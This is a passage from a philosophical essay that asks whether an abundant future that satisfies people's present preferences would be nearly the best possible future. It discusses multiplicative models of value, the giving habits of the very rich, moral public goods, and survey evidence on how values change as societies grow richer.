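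His second argument is that we could be wrong in many ways. Suppose we are 95% sure of each of fifteen independent claims, such as the claim that abortion is not a catastrophe or the claim that our prisons are not one. We should then be only about 46% sure (0.95¹⁵) that all fifteen are true.

The chance of at least one mistake depends on how the fifteen possible mistakes, each with a 5% chance, are related. If a society that reasons well tends to get everything right, the mistakes occur together, and in the extreme case the chance of at least one is only 5%. If no two could be real at once, the chance is 15 × 5% = 75%. Williams thinks the real chance is higher than it would be if the mistakes were independent, because some are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, and because the full list is much longer than fifteen.

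The historical argument is weaker when we apply it to a society that satisfies everyone's preferences. Most slaves wanted to be free, so a society that gave them what they wanted would have ended slavery. Satisfying preferences would remove many of the wrongs on Williams's list of past catastrophes.

Some of his other examples would remain even if everyone's present preferences were satisfied. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people. More than 800,000 American couples divorce each year after promising to stay together for life. If keeping promises matters as much as not harming people, these divorces could be a catastrophe even when both spouses are glad to part.

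The divorce example will seem absurd to many readers, and it shows how much the argument relies on moral realism, the view that there are moral truths regardless of what anyone thinks. Williams says that he assumes this. Someone who thinks morality depends only on what people endorse can deny that a practice everyone endorses, with no unwilling victim, could be a catastrophe.

Williams would make finding our mistakes an urgent priority, and he is willing to consider more austere lifestyles and less privacy for its sake, though few people now want either. Abundance would make the research easy to fund, but contented people may not see why they need it.

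### Losses without complaints

Moorhouse and MacAskill list several mistakes that a rich and free society could make. One is to tolerate too much suffering out of respect for people's autonomy. Suppose people spend 99% of their time happy and 1% in agony, which they accept in order to live as they choose. If an hour of agony is as bad as an hour of happiness is good, this future has 98% of the value of one without agony. If agony counts ten times as much, it has 89%, just short of near-best. If agony counts a hundred times as much, this future is slightly worse than extinction, although everyone in it would choose the same life again. A defender of this society could say that people's own choices settle how much their suffering matters, so the society has made no mistake.

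A society could also ban its most valuable goods, perhaps because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs. If the law forbids a safe technique that could make experiences ten times as valuable, people get a tenth of the value they could have had. People who have never tried it would have little reason to campaign for it.

Diversity is even easier to lose without noticing. People get bored if their own days are all the same, but each person lives only one life, so nobody would get bored from everyone's lives being the same. If a society consisted of identical people who all loved their lives, only someone who valued variety for its own sake would find it lacking.

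Inequality seems a weaker case. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine some groups living short, natural human lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful digital ones. If each group prefers its own way of life, the inequality causes no envy, so it counts as a loss only if inequality is bad in itself. But then shortening the long lives would make the world better in one respect, even though it would benefit nobody. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Some egalitarians accept this but say the change would still make the world worse overall.

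Another mistake is to care less about later years simply because they are later. MacAskill gives the example of a society that discounts each year after 2100 by 2%. It can improve one year, but doing so would make every year from 2250 onwards worse by half that amount, for a million years. With his numbers, the society would refuse, because the discounted loss is about 1.3 times the gain. If the losses start in 2270 instead, the discounted loss is 0.88 of the gain, so the society accepts and loses nearly 500,000 units of value for each unit it gains. Nobody alive when it makes the choice would be worse off, unless they lived to 2270 or cared about those who did.

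A society can't avoid these mistakes just by being cautious. Williams points out that many of them have an opposite mistake that could be just as bad, and Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a society obsessed with moral error might become meddling and paranoid.

### Beauty and nature with no one to benefit

Some philosophers think that things can be good even if they are good for nobody. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist, though he later came to think that nothing is good in itself unless it involves some consciousness.

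In a similar example that Richard Routley gave in 1973, the last man on Earth spends his final days destroying every plant and animal he can. No human will ever miss them, but most people think he does something wrong. One explanation is that living nature has value of its own. Another is that we are judging the man, who seems spiteful. We could test these explanations by imagining that a volcano destroys the same plants and animals after he dies. If that seems just as regrettable, the value of nature explains the reaction better, although some of the regret may be for the animals' own sake.

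If beauty and wild nature matter in themselves, people who want neither could lose them without complaint. They might replace the last forests with virtual ones and enjoy those more. The common-sense utopia avoids this because its Earth is by definition a natural paradise, but satisfying present preferences would protect forests only as far as people now want them.

This kind of value can also make a modest future look better. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an environmentalist view on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an eternal nature preserve. A contented society around one star, with no wish to expand, would nearly achieve this. On the view that a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren rock, the same society would miss out on almost all the value it could create.

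### Purpose when every problem is solved

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do if technology could solve every practical problem. Losing paid work alone would still leave them reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. But if a pill kept them fit, a machine could put Spanish directly into their brains, and robots were better at raising children, those activities would also lose much of their practical point, a condition Bostrom calls deep redundancy.

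The same technology could abolish boredom, so people need not *feel* that their lives are pointless. It could make Rawls's man who counts blades of grass endlessly fascinated by his lawns. Bostrom therefore distinguishes feeling interested from having an interesting life. On a simple form of hedonism, the feeling is enough. But if achievement is good in itself, a society that abolished boredom this way might lose a great deal without missing it.

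One reply is that people can create purposes. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand but chooses to use a club from a distance, which makes skill matter. Other people's wishes can also give someone a purpose that a machine can't take over. If your sister wants *you* to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice can't take your place. Bostrom counts self-imposed goals and cultural ties like these among the things that could make life in such a world good, along with pleasure, rich experience and activities people do for their own sake.

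Games may not replace every kind of purpose. A surgeon who wants her patients to live loses nothing when machines cure them all. But if she wants to be the one who saves them, her want can be satisfied only if people are ill. Satisfying it would be a strange aim for a good society, so perhaps we should accept that this kind of purpose will disappear.

Losing the purpose people find in fighting disease and poverty might not count against the claim that satisfying present preferences is nearly enough. We are comparing futures with the best feasible one, and if that future also contains no disease or poverty, it lacks this purpose too. The comparison changes only if the best future deliberately leaves people some serious problems to solve for themselves.

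### Value as a product of factors

A future that lacks one of these goods might lose a little of its value or almost all of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may behave like a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In that case, high scores on most factors can't make up for a very low score on one. In their example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

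In their toy model of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a future's value *V* averages (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. The chance that *V* is at least *v* is

1 − *v* × (1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = ln(1/*v*).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the formula. It reproduces the essay's scores of 0.034 for the 75th percentile and about 0.48 for the 99.9th. To find the share of futures at least half as good as the 99.9th percentile, we set *v* to 0.239. Then *L* is 1.431, the bracket is 4.119, and the share is 1 − 0.984, or 1.6%.

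However, the benchmark for a best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64. By that benchmark, only 0.6% of futures are mostly great, and about one in 3,800 is near-best. A moral view counts as fussy below 1%, so this result falls in the fussy range, while the earlier one does not.

Satisfying present preferences would presumably secure some of the factors. If it guaranteed perfect scores for happiness and freedom and left the other three to chance, the probability of a mostly-great future would rise from 0.6% to 11%, but the probability of a near-best one would still be only 2%. If it secured four factors and left one to chance, those probabilities would be 68% and 42%.

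### Changing the model

These results come from assumptions that nobody has tested. The factors may be few, may rise and fall together, or may add up instead of multiplying. The table compares each version with its own 99.99th percentile.

| Model | Average score | Mostly great | Near-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Two independent factors, multiplied | 0.25 | 16% | 0.7% |
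| Five factors that always have the same score, multiplied | 0.17 | 13% | 2% |
| Five independent factors, averaged | 0.50 | 62% | 0.4% |

Whether mostly-great futures are rare depends heavily on the model. Near-best futures are rare in all four models, largely because each factor is as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9, so the results seem to support Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly because of that assumption. If every factor scored between 0.8 and 1, more than nine in ten futures would be mostly great, even with five factors multiplied together. A rich, free and peaceful society might well score that highly on happiness, but its score for how it treats digital minds could be high or low.

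Some goods probably multiply together, while others add. On the total view, a population's value is the number of lives times their average wellbeing, so a billion lives at zero wellbeing are worth nothing. It is less clear that diversity works this way. A world of identical, joyful people is missing something, but it is hard to believe that it is nearly worthless. If diversity is one of five equally important goods that add up, a world without it loses at most a fifth of the possible value.

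Moorhouse and MacAskill support the multiplicative model with examples from ordinary life. Wealth seems to be distributed roughly as if it were the product of many factors, and they suggest that severe depression can pull an otherwise excellent life down towards the average. But money is only a means to other things, and depression may do so much damage because it lowers the other factors too. Neither example gives much evidence about whether beauty, equality or diversity multiplies the value of a civilisation.

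The model also has no futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below zero. A better version would allow one factor, the quality of what a civilisation creates, to be negative. It would allow only one because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a world that was both cruel and miserable would count as good. If quality is −0.5, raising the civilisation's scale from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the total from −0.1 to −0.4. Giving humanity more resources and power would then be harmful unless people also got the quality right.

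### Whether a fragile future is worth improving

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) summarises MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Moorhouse's username is finm. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that if almost any mistake can ruin the future, preventing a few mistakes matters less, though it may seem to matter more. If value is the product of many factors, fixing a few still leaves many others wrong. Going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible value is a tenfold improvement, but the gain is tiny compared with the best.

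Shulman thinks there is far more to gain in worlds where people would mostly get things right on their own, perhaps because they are wealthy, well informed and good at bargaining. In those worlds, the important thing is to prevent a disruption, such as a permanent dictatorship run on somebody's whims.

MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors. He agreed if there are a hundred, but perhaps not if there are five. In the toy model, making one factor perfect doubles the average value. With five factors, the average rises from 0.031 to 0.063, which is a worthwhile gain. With a hundred, it rises from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. MacAskill added that we could focus on worlds where society has already got every other factor right. If the remaining factor would otherwise average ½, perfecting it adds 0.5 to the average value.

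He accepts Shulman's argument if the future goes well by default because people work out what is good and pursue it. He rejects it if the future goes well only because the correct moral view is easy to satisfy, since giving the best future a score of 1 on every view doesn't show that equally much is at stake under each of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest linking the factors. If all five always have the same score, their average value rises more than fivefold, from 1/32 to 1/6, although each factor still averages ½. This happens because good scores then occur together, rather than in futures that score badly on another factor. However, the share of futures worth less than 0.001 also rises, from 18% to 25%.

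The replies don't explain how to link the factors, but Williams's proposals might link them. Open debate, reliable science and laws that expire unless people renew them would help a society correct many kinds of mistake at once. They would also make it less likely that one neglected problem, such as the treatment of animals, spoils an otherwise good future.

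## What people do with wealth beyond their own wants

Most people have altruistic preferences as well as wants for themselves, and abundance would leave them a great deal to spend on those preferences. The objections so far mostly assume that people who have what they want for themselves will leave the rest of their resources idle or use them badly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* sets out the argument that extremely rich people with even a weak preference for promoting the good would want to spend almost everything on it. If so, it is good that people's own wants take few resources to satisfy, because that leaves nearly all resources for something better.

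### Spending the surplus

Suppose a person with wealth W spends c on themselves and g on wider goals, so c + g = W. Their utility is ln c + b·g, where the small number b measures how much they care about each unit spent on wider goals. Spending one more unit on themselves adds 1/c to their utility, which shrinks as c grows, while spending it on wider goals always adds b. They therefore spend on themselves until 1/c falls to b, at c = 1/b. Someone with less than 1/b spends everything on themselves, and anyone richer spends 1/b on themselves and the rest on wider goals.

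Someone who now gives away 1% of their wealth spends the other 99% on themselves, and that amount must equal 1/b, where b is the weight they give to wider goals. If they become a thousand times richer, they still spend the same amount on themselves, but it is now only about 0.1% of their wealth, and they give away the other 99.9%. An equally rich person who cares ten times as much about wider goals would give away 99.99%, so at this level of wealth it hardly matters how generous people are, as long as they care a little.

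This result depends on spending on wider goals having no diminishing returns. If a person's utility is instead ln c + a·ln g, where a is another small number, they split their money in the same proportion however rich they are. In an intermediate case, utility from their own wants follows the 1 − 1/c curve, which has a ceiling, and utility from wider goals is a·ln g. The table shows what share someone who now gives 1% would give after becoming richer.

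| Own wants | Wider goals | 10 times richer | 1,000 times richer | A million times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln c | b·g | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 − 1/c | a·ln g | 8.5% | 73% | 99% |
| ln c | a·ln g | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Forethought expects decision-makers after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than those today. At that level of wealth, the first two rows give nearly the same result, and only the kind of person in the last row keeps most of their wealth for themselves.

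### Selfish wants that keep growing

The argument fails if people also have a selfish want for which each additional unit is worth as much as the last. Forethought's examples include someone who values 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants more and more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. Let y be spending on such a want and s its value per unit, so that utility is ln c + s·y + b·g. Each unit of y always adds s, and each unit of giving, g, always adds b. If s is even slightly larger than b, the person spends 1/s on ordinary consumption, c, puts everything else into y and gives nothing away.

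Nobody can buy copies of themselves yet, so people's present behaviour doesn't show how large their s is. A person who gives away 1% today might give away 99.9% when a thousand times richer if nothing like y is for sale, and nothing if it is. Competition for status could also leave nothing to give away, because two rivals could spend everything they have without either gaining status over the other.

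Even if b is larger than s, the model predicts only how much people spend on wider goals, not which goals they choose. One person might fill galaxies with temples, and another might keep them empty as nature reserves. Forethought points out that these ideological wants may fade as slowly as the wish to do good, and that people may never have examined the moral views behind them. On a linear view, a future in which people give away almost everything could therefore still fall far short of the best.

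### What the very rich give now

Billionaires are already thousands of times richer than ordinary households, so they provide a test of the surplus model. Fortune (2025) reported that the 3,028 billionaires on the Forbes list had a combined $16.1 trillion. Forethought uses a figure of $16 trillion and assumes a 5% return after inflation, which would let billionaires spend or give away $800 billion a year without reducing their real wealth. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

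The $50 billion is a rough estimate. Forethought starts from a figure of $190 billion for total giving in 2022 by people with more than $30 million. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would have given a little under $50 billion if everyone in the group gave in proportion to their wealth.

Newer American figures are higher. *Slow Philanthropy* (Bradach 2026) reports that households with at least $500 million give 1.2% of their assets a year, which would be 24% of a 5% return. But Bradach, whose organisation advises wealthy donors, also cites a count in which American billionaires worth $5.7 trillion had given or pledged $185 billion over ten years. That is about 0.3% of their present wealth a year, or 6% of a 5% return. These sources count different people and different kinds of gift, so the true share of the return could be from about 6% to 24%.

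The 1.2% was about the same in 2023 as in 2017, although fortunes grew greatly in between. This fits the last row of the table, where people give a constant share. Under the surplus model, nearly all the extra wealth should have gone to wider goals. Fortunes have kept growing since. According to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026), 3,428 billionaires now hold $20.1 trillion. The total rose by $4 trillion in one year, partly because new people joined the list. That increase is 80 times Forethought's estimate of what billionaires give in a year.

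Billionaires look more generous if we compare their giving with their spending. They reinvest most of their returns, and Forethought guesses that giving makes up 20% to 50% of what they spend. They might eventually give the reinvested money to good causes too, and many say they will. Since 2010, about 200 of the richest Americans have signed the Giving Pledge, promising to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or at death. Bradach cites research by the Institute for Policy Studies that found fewer than half of the signatories who had died had kept the promise, and only one living family had already done so. However, estate records are incomplete, and most signatories are still alive.

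What donors support matters as well as how much they give. Bradach reports that about 80% of the largest American gifts have gone to universities, hospitals and other major institutions, although most large donors say they want to achieve social change, such as fairer health care.

### Foreign aid

Rich countries give a smaller share of their income to people in poorer ones. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the main donor governments spent $174.3 billion on aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, down from 0.34% in 2024. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

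Changes in aid seem to have little to do with wealth. According to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), aid rose by 32.7% after inflation between 2019 and 2023, as governments responded to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. In 2025, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest drop on record, while the economy grew by 1.7%. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Aid is also an imperfect measure of altruism. About 13% of it paid for refugees inside the donor countries, and when spending by EU institutions is included, Ukraine received more than all of sub-Saharan Africa.

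### Why present giving is weak evidence

Forethought concludes only that billionaires' behaviour "weakly suggests" that far greater wealth won't raise the share people spend altruistically. That behaviour does count against the simplest surplus model, in which people give away whatever is left after satisfying their own wants. Under that model, an ordinary person who gives 1% and then becomes a billionaire should give away more than 99.9%, and hardly any billionaires do.

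How billionaires use their money today is limited evidence of what people a million times richer than today's decision-makers would do. Billionaires are an unusual group, partly because people who give money away as they earn it are less likely to become billionaires. Some also think they are already doing good. Bradach names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jeff Bezos among those who argue that building a transformative company can itself be philanthropy. Others hesitate for reasons that might not last. Many donors ask after about ten years whether they have had any effect, and some then cut back. Wealth managers earn more when their clients keep their money, and even some billionaires feel insecure. Good AI advisers might help with all three problems.

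Other differences suggest that people in the future would give away less than billionaires do now. Future technology may let them buy a thousand more years of life or copies of themselves, which billionaires can't yet do. Status would also still matter, since even someone with a few billion dollars may feel behind people with tens of billions, as Bradach observes.

### Paying for shared goals together

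People may also give little because they decide separately. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that he benefited just as much from the relief of poverty when someone else paid for it, and that people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did. *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) applies this idea to a society of nobles and peasants. Each noble cares too little about the peasants to give much alone, but all the nobles might prefer a heavy tax on themselves, because the others would then have to pay too.

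Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends this argument to the far future. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, and everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and doesn't care about other people's simulations.

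If everyone decides alone, they all choose simulations, and each gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to choose the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much per galaxy, or 1,000 units. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own values, although nobody has become less selfish.

A more detailed example adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility is √x + 0.025·y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)·G, where x is their spending on basics such as food and shelter, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and G is everyone's total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion and, when power is shared, ten billion people.

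| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost all | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, jointly | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When a person already spends x dollars on basics, another dollar on basics adds 1/(2√x) to their utility. A dollar of simulations adds 0.025, which is more than basics add after the first $400, so people who decide alone spend $400 on basics and the rest on simulations. If they decide jointly, each dollar a person contributes brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's utility. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, and more than a dollar of basics adds after the first $100, so they spend $100 on basics and the rest on the shared good. Each person's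 utility rises from 260 to 505.

So people can fall well short of what they now want even when each spends their own money exactly as they like. This supports the full-preference standard over the self-interested one, since people in this case would gladly trade their private simulations for something they want for the world.

### What joint funding needs

Joint funding of the shared good works only if power is widely shared. In the detailed example, people value simulations five billion times as much as the shared good, so joint funding is worthwhile only if more than five billion people take part. With four billion, they would buy none of it. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

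People also need a way to make one another contribute. Someone who spends their $10,000 selfishly while everyone else contributes gets a utility of about 755, compared with 505 for those who keep to the agreement. If everybody does this, everyone's utility falls back to 260. Governments solve this problem by taxing people, and Forethought tentatively favours governments that can tax citizens to fund the shared goals those citizens vote for.

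Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would work as well. Suppose everyone who signs a contract pays a dollar, but only if at least 90% of the population signs. Each person is tempted to let the others pay. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own simulations, Forethought calculates that the contract succeeds about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.1% as much, the chance is 99%. If they value it 0.001% as much, the chance is 0.001%, even though each signatory would gain $900 of value for a dollar if the contract succeeded. Requiring everyone to sign removes the temptation, but then one stubborn or confused person can block the contract.

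Technology could make free-riding easier. Someone who expects a contract to fund a shared good could edit their own mind to stop caring about that good. Nobody would then ask them to pay, and their original preference would still be satisfied if others funded the good. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it.

Forethought also discusses a stranger solution. The universe may contain huge numbers of beings who reason much as we do. Under evidential decision theory, one theory of rational choice, you should treat your own decision as evidence about theirs. If you spend a dollar on something you all value, you can expect them to do so too. You then can't free-ride on them, because your decision to do so would be evidence that they will free-ride as well. Even a dictator would therefore have reason to fund shared goals. But few people now reason this way, and Forethought's researchers disagree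 about how large the effect would be.

### When it makes no difference

Joint funding doesn't change how much people give if they always spend a fixed share on wider goals, as in the last row of the earlier table. A person who gives 1% still gives 1% when the agreement makes each dollar ten billion times as effective. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave now, since those who learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar rarely change how much they give. The steady 1.2% among rich Americans fits the same pattern, which is a serious problem for the argument.

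Sharing power widely can reduce spending on shared goals. Suppose each person wants one unit of resources for themselves and would spend anything beyond that on shared goals. A dictator who owned 20 billion units would keep one and spend the rest this way, while ten billion people with two units each would keep half of the total. However, the dictator might choose bad goals.

People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to their nation at 0.01 per unit and the universally shared good at 0.0001. If each person contributes one unit, cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists is worth 10 million to the nationalist (10⁹ × 0.01), while cooperating with all ten billion people is worth 1 million (10¹⁰ × 0.0001). The nationalist therefore joins the national scheme, and universal goals may go unfunded even though everyone values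 them.

The goals that most people share might also be poor ones. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers worse than nothing, and vast nature reserves in space, which it thinks would have no value. Humans might agree to fill the galaxies with happy humans even though other kinds of mind could flourish far more with the same resources. If joint funding works, even slight concern for a shared goal can direct most of the world's wealth towards it, so which wider goals people share would matter more to the future than how much they care about them.

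## Evidence from affluent societies on how values change

Wealth may change what people want. If people turn to better goals once they stop worrying about money, satisfying everyone's present preferences could be a good first step towards a near-best future, because their later preferences would correct the mistakes in their present ones. The rich societies of the past half-century offer some evidence on whether this happens.

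The best-known account of how values changed in affluent societies comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), he suggested that Western Europeans were starting to care less about economic and physical security and more about freedom and self-expression. He later called the older priorities "materialist" and the newer ones "post-materialist".

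### Inglehart's theory

Inglehart combined two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to their most important unmet need and pay little attention to needs they have already met. The socialisation hypothesis is that people largely keep the priorities they formed while growing up.

Together, the scarcity and socialisation hypotheses imply that values change slowly, whereas the scarcity hypothesis alone would imply that people's priorities change as soon as they become richer. People who grew up hungry go on worrying about security after they become comfortable, so society's values change mainly because these people die and people who grew up in comfort replace them. Suppose materialists outnumber post-materialists by 50 percentage points among the oldest sixth of adults, and post-materialists lead by 5 points among the young people who replace them. The balance in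 the whole adult population then moves about 9 points towards post-materialism (55 ÷ 6), although nobody has changed their mind.

What matters in the theory is how secure people feel, which depends on the welfare state and on peace as well as on income.

To measure priorities, interviewers ask people which of four goals should be their country's most important and second most important over the next ten or fifteen years: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in important government decisions, or protecting freedom of speech. People who pick order and prices count as materialists, those who pick political say and free speech count as post-materialists, and everyone else counts as "mixed". Because the question is about the country, the answers are weak evidence of what people want for their own lives.

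### What the surveys found

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, reviewed 35 years of survey answers from Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among people under 25. To see whether people become more materialist as they age, Inglehart followed people born in the same decade from survey to survey, and he found no tendency for them to do so. He also notes that poor countries without much economic growth show no such gap between young and old, which they should if ageing caused it.

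In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one across the six countries and by three to one in the United States. By 2006, post-materialists were slightly ahead in Western Europe and twice as numerous as materialists in the United States. In Sweden, post-materialists led by five to one. But Russia had 28 materialists for every post-materialist, and Pakistan had 55.

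Views on particular moral questions changed too. In five of the six countries (all but Belgium), the share of people who said homosexuality is never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. The share who thought men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce fell from 34% in 1990 to 20% in 2006.

Generational replacement can't easily explain the whole change in attitudes to homosexuality. In 1981, 34% of people aged 18 to 24 said it was never justifiable, compared with 75% of those aged 65 or over. At least half the adults of 2006 had already been adults in 1981. If none of them had changed their minds, and the youngest had been the most tolerant, those who held this view would have made up at least 17% of all adults in 2006. The total was only 21%, so very few younger adults could have held it. More likely, many people changed their minds as adults, and Inglehart agrees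 that replacement was not the only cause.

The changes also show a risk of making a society's present preferences permanent. If Western Europeans had voted in 1981 for laws that nobody could repeal, they would have bound their grandchildren to views that many of the voters later gave up.

### Whether the question measures values

Critics think answers to the four-goal question partly reflect the state of the economy. Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, argued that much of the apparent growth of post-materialism in several countries after 1980 arose because the question had no option about unemployment. In the 1970s, people worried about inflation could choose "fighting rising prices", but in the early 1980s inflation fell and unemployment rose. Respondents count as materialist only if they choose rising prices, so people who worried about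 jobs instead were classed as "mixed" or post-materialist, however much they cared about economic security.

Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, tested this with an experiment in Canada in 1996, when inflation was 1.6% and unemployment 9.7%. About 700 randomly chosen people got the standard question, and about 700 others got a version with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". In the first group, 15% chose prices as the most important goal, while in the second, 52% chose jobs. The table compares the resulting classifications with those expected if people picked two of the four goals at random.

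| Type | Prices version | Jobs version | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 25% | 38% | 17% |
| Mixed | 58% | 51% | 67% |
| Post-materialist | 17% | 11% | 17% |

Changing one phrase moved the balance between the two types by 19 points. The answers to the standard question are also close to what random choices would produce. Only one of the six possible pairs of goals is materialist and only one is post-materialist, so people with no settled priorities would produce the figures in the last column. This is one reason to examine individuals' answers as well as national totals, as the political scientists Darren Davis and Christian Davenport urged in the same year.

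Even so, random answers can't produce a ratio of 12 to 1 among older Europeans or 55 to 1 in Pakistan. Economic conditions also can't easily explain why young and old people in the same country gave such different answers in the same year. The criticism weakens the evidence about how fast Western Europe changed after 1980 more than it weakens the evidence that generations differed.

The two sides also disagreed about national trends. According to Clarke and colleagues, post-materialists became more common in eight West European countries when unemployment rose, the opposite of what Inglehart's theory predicts. Inglehart and his co-authors replied that this result disappears if the analysis includes a steady upward trend to represent generational replacement. The critics answered that the data can't separate such a trend from the one-off switch from inflation to unemployment in the early 1980s.

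Other researchers question why the generations differed. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers, and that younger people scored higher because they had more education. Tormos (2012) concluded that people keep learning political values throughout their lives, and linked steady change within generations to Europe's growing prosperity. If adults can change their values, those alive today might also come to want different things in a richer world.

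The political scientist Scott Flanagan argued for more than twenty years that Inglehart's question mixes attitudes to wealth with attitudes to authority. For example, a monk who wants public order but has no interest in money might choose order and freedom of speech, and would then count as "mixed", just like a shopkeeper who chooses fighting rising prices and freedom of speech.

### Rich countries and the rest of the world

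Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that appear in every round of the World Values Survey, an international project that has questioned representative samples of adults since 1981. Its data run through the seventh round, finished in the early 2020s, and cover more than 400,000 people in 76 countries with at least two rounds each. If wealth changes values in the same way everywhere, countries should instead become more alike as poorer ones catch up.

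Countries diverged most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and on whether children should learn obedience. On average, countries in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more permissive on these questions, while countries in Asia and Africa changed little. Between the first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

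Pakistan is still poor, so Inglehart's theory doesn't predict that it would follow Australia. Hong Kong is a better test because its average income was similar to Canada's, at about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, and Hong Kong in 2020 was still less accepting than Canada had been in 2000.

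In the theory's defense, many older people in Hong Kong grew up poor, so its values may still be catching up. The gaps between countries also grew more slowly in the later rounds. But geography has become a stronger predictor of which countries share values, and religion predicts it too, even among countries with similar incomes. Wealth may give each society more freedom to develop the values it already had.

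### People who suddenly became richer

Rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides wealth, and so do rich and poor people. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, compared the richest 5% of Americans with a representative sample of everyone else. In an experiment where their choices affected workers' pay, the rich transferred less to the lower-paid worker than the others did. This might be because wealth made them less generous, or because people who don't mind inequality are more likely to become rich.

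Lotteries help separate these explanations. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000, and compared winners of different amounts. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to government redistribution, but their broader views about inequality had hardly changed.

*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, gave similar results. It used the same survey of 3,362 Swedish lottery players that showed lasting gains in life satisfaction. For each $100,000 won, opposition to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance rose by 0.044 standard deviations on a combined scale. The study found no significant effect on trust in other people, on moral views about various behaviours, or on attitudes to foreign aid, refugees, the environment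 or redistribution.

Brännlund and colleagues also compared the effects of winning money with the usual differences between richer and poorer Swedes. Higher earners are more opposed to redistribution, but winning money did not make people more opposed to it, which suggests that something other than money explains the difference. Opposition to taxes on wealth rose by at least as much as the usual difference would predict, so self-interest could explain all of that difference. Oswald and Powdthavee (2014) had found that larger wins made people more right-wing, but Brännlund and colleagues found no statistically significant change in where winners placed themselves between left and right.

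Regular payments didn't change people's values much either. In an American experiment, charities gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. According to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the larger payments left political preferences largely unchanged, though some evidence suggested that recipients came to see work as more important. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* adds that recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards their own and other racial groups. The researchers think this was probably because recipients were in a better mood.

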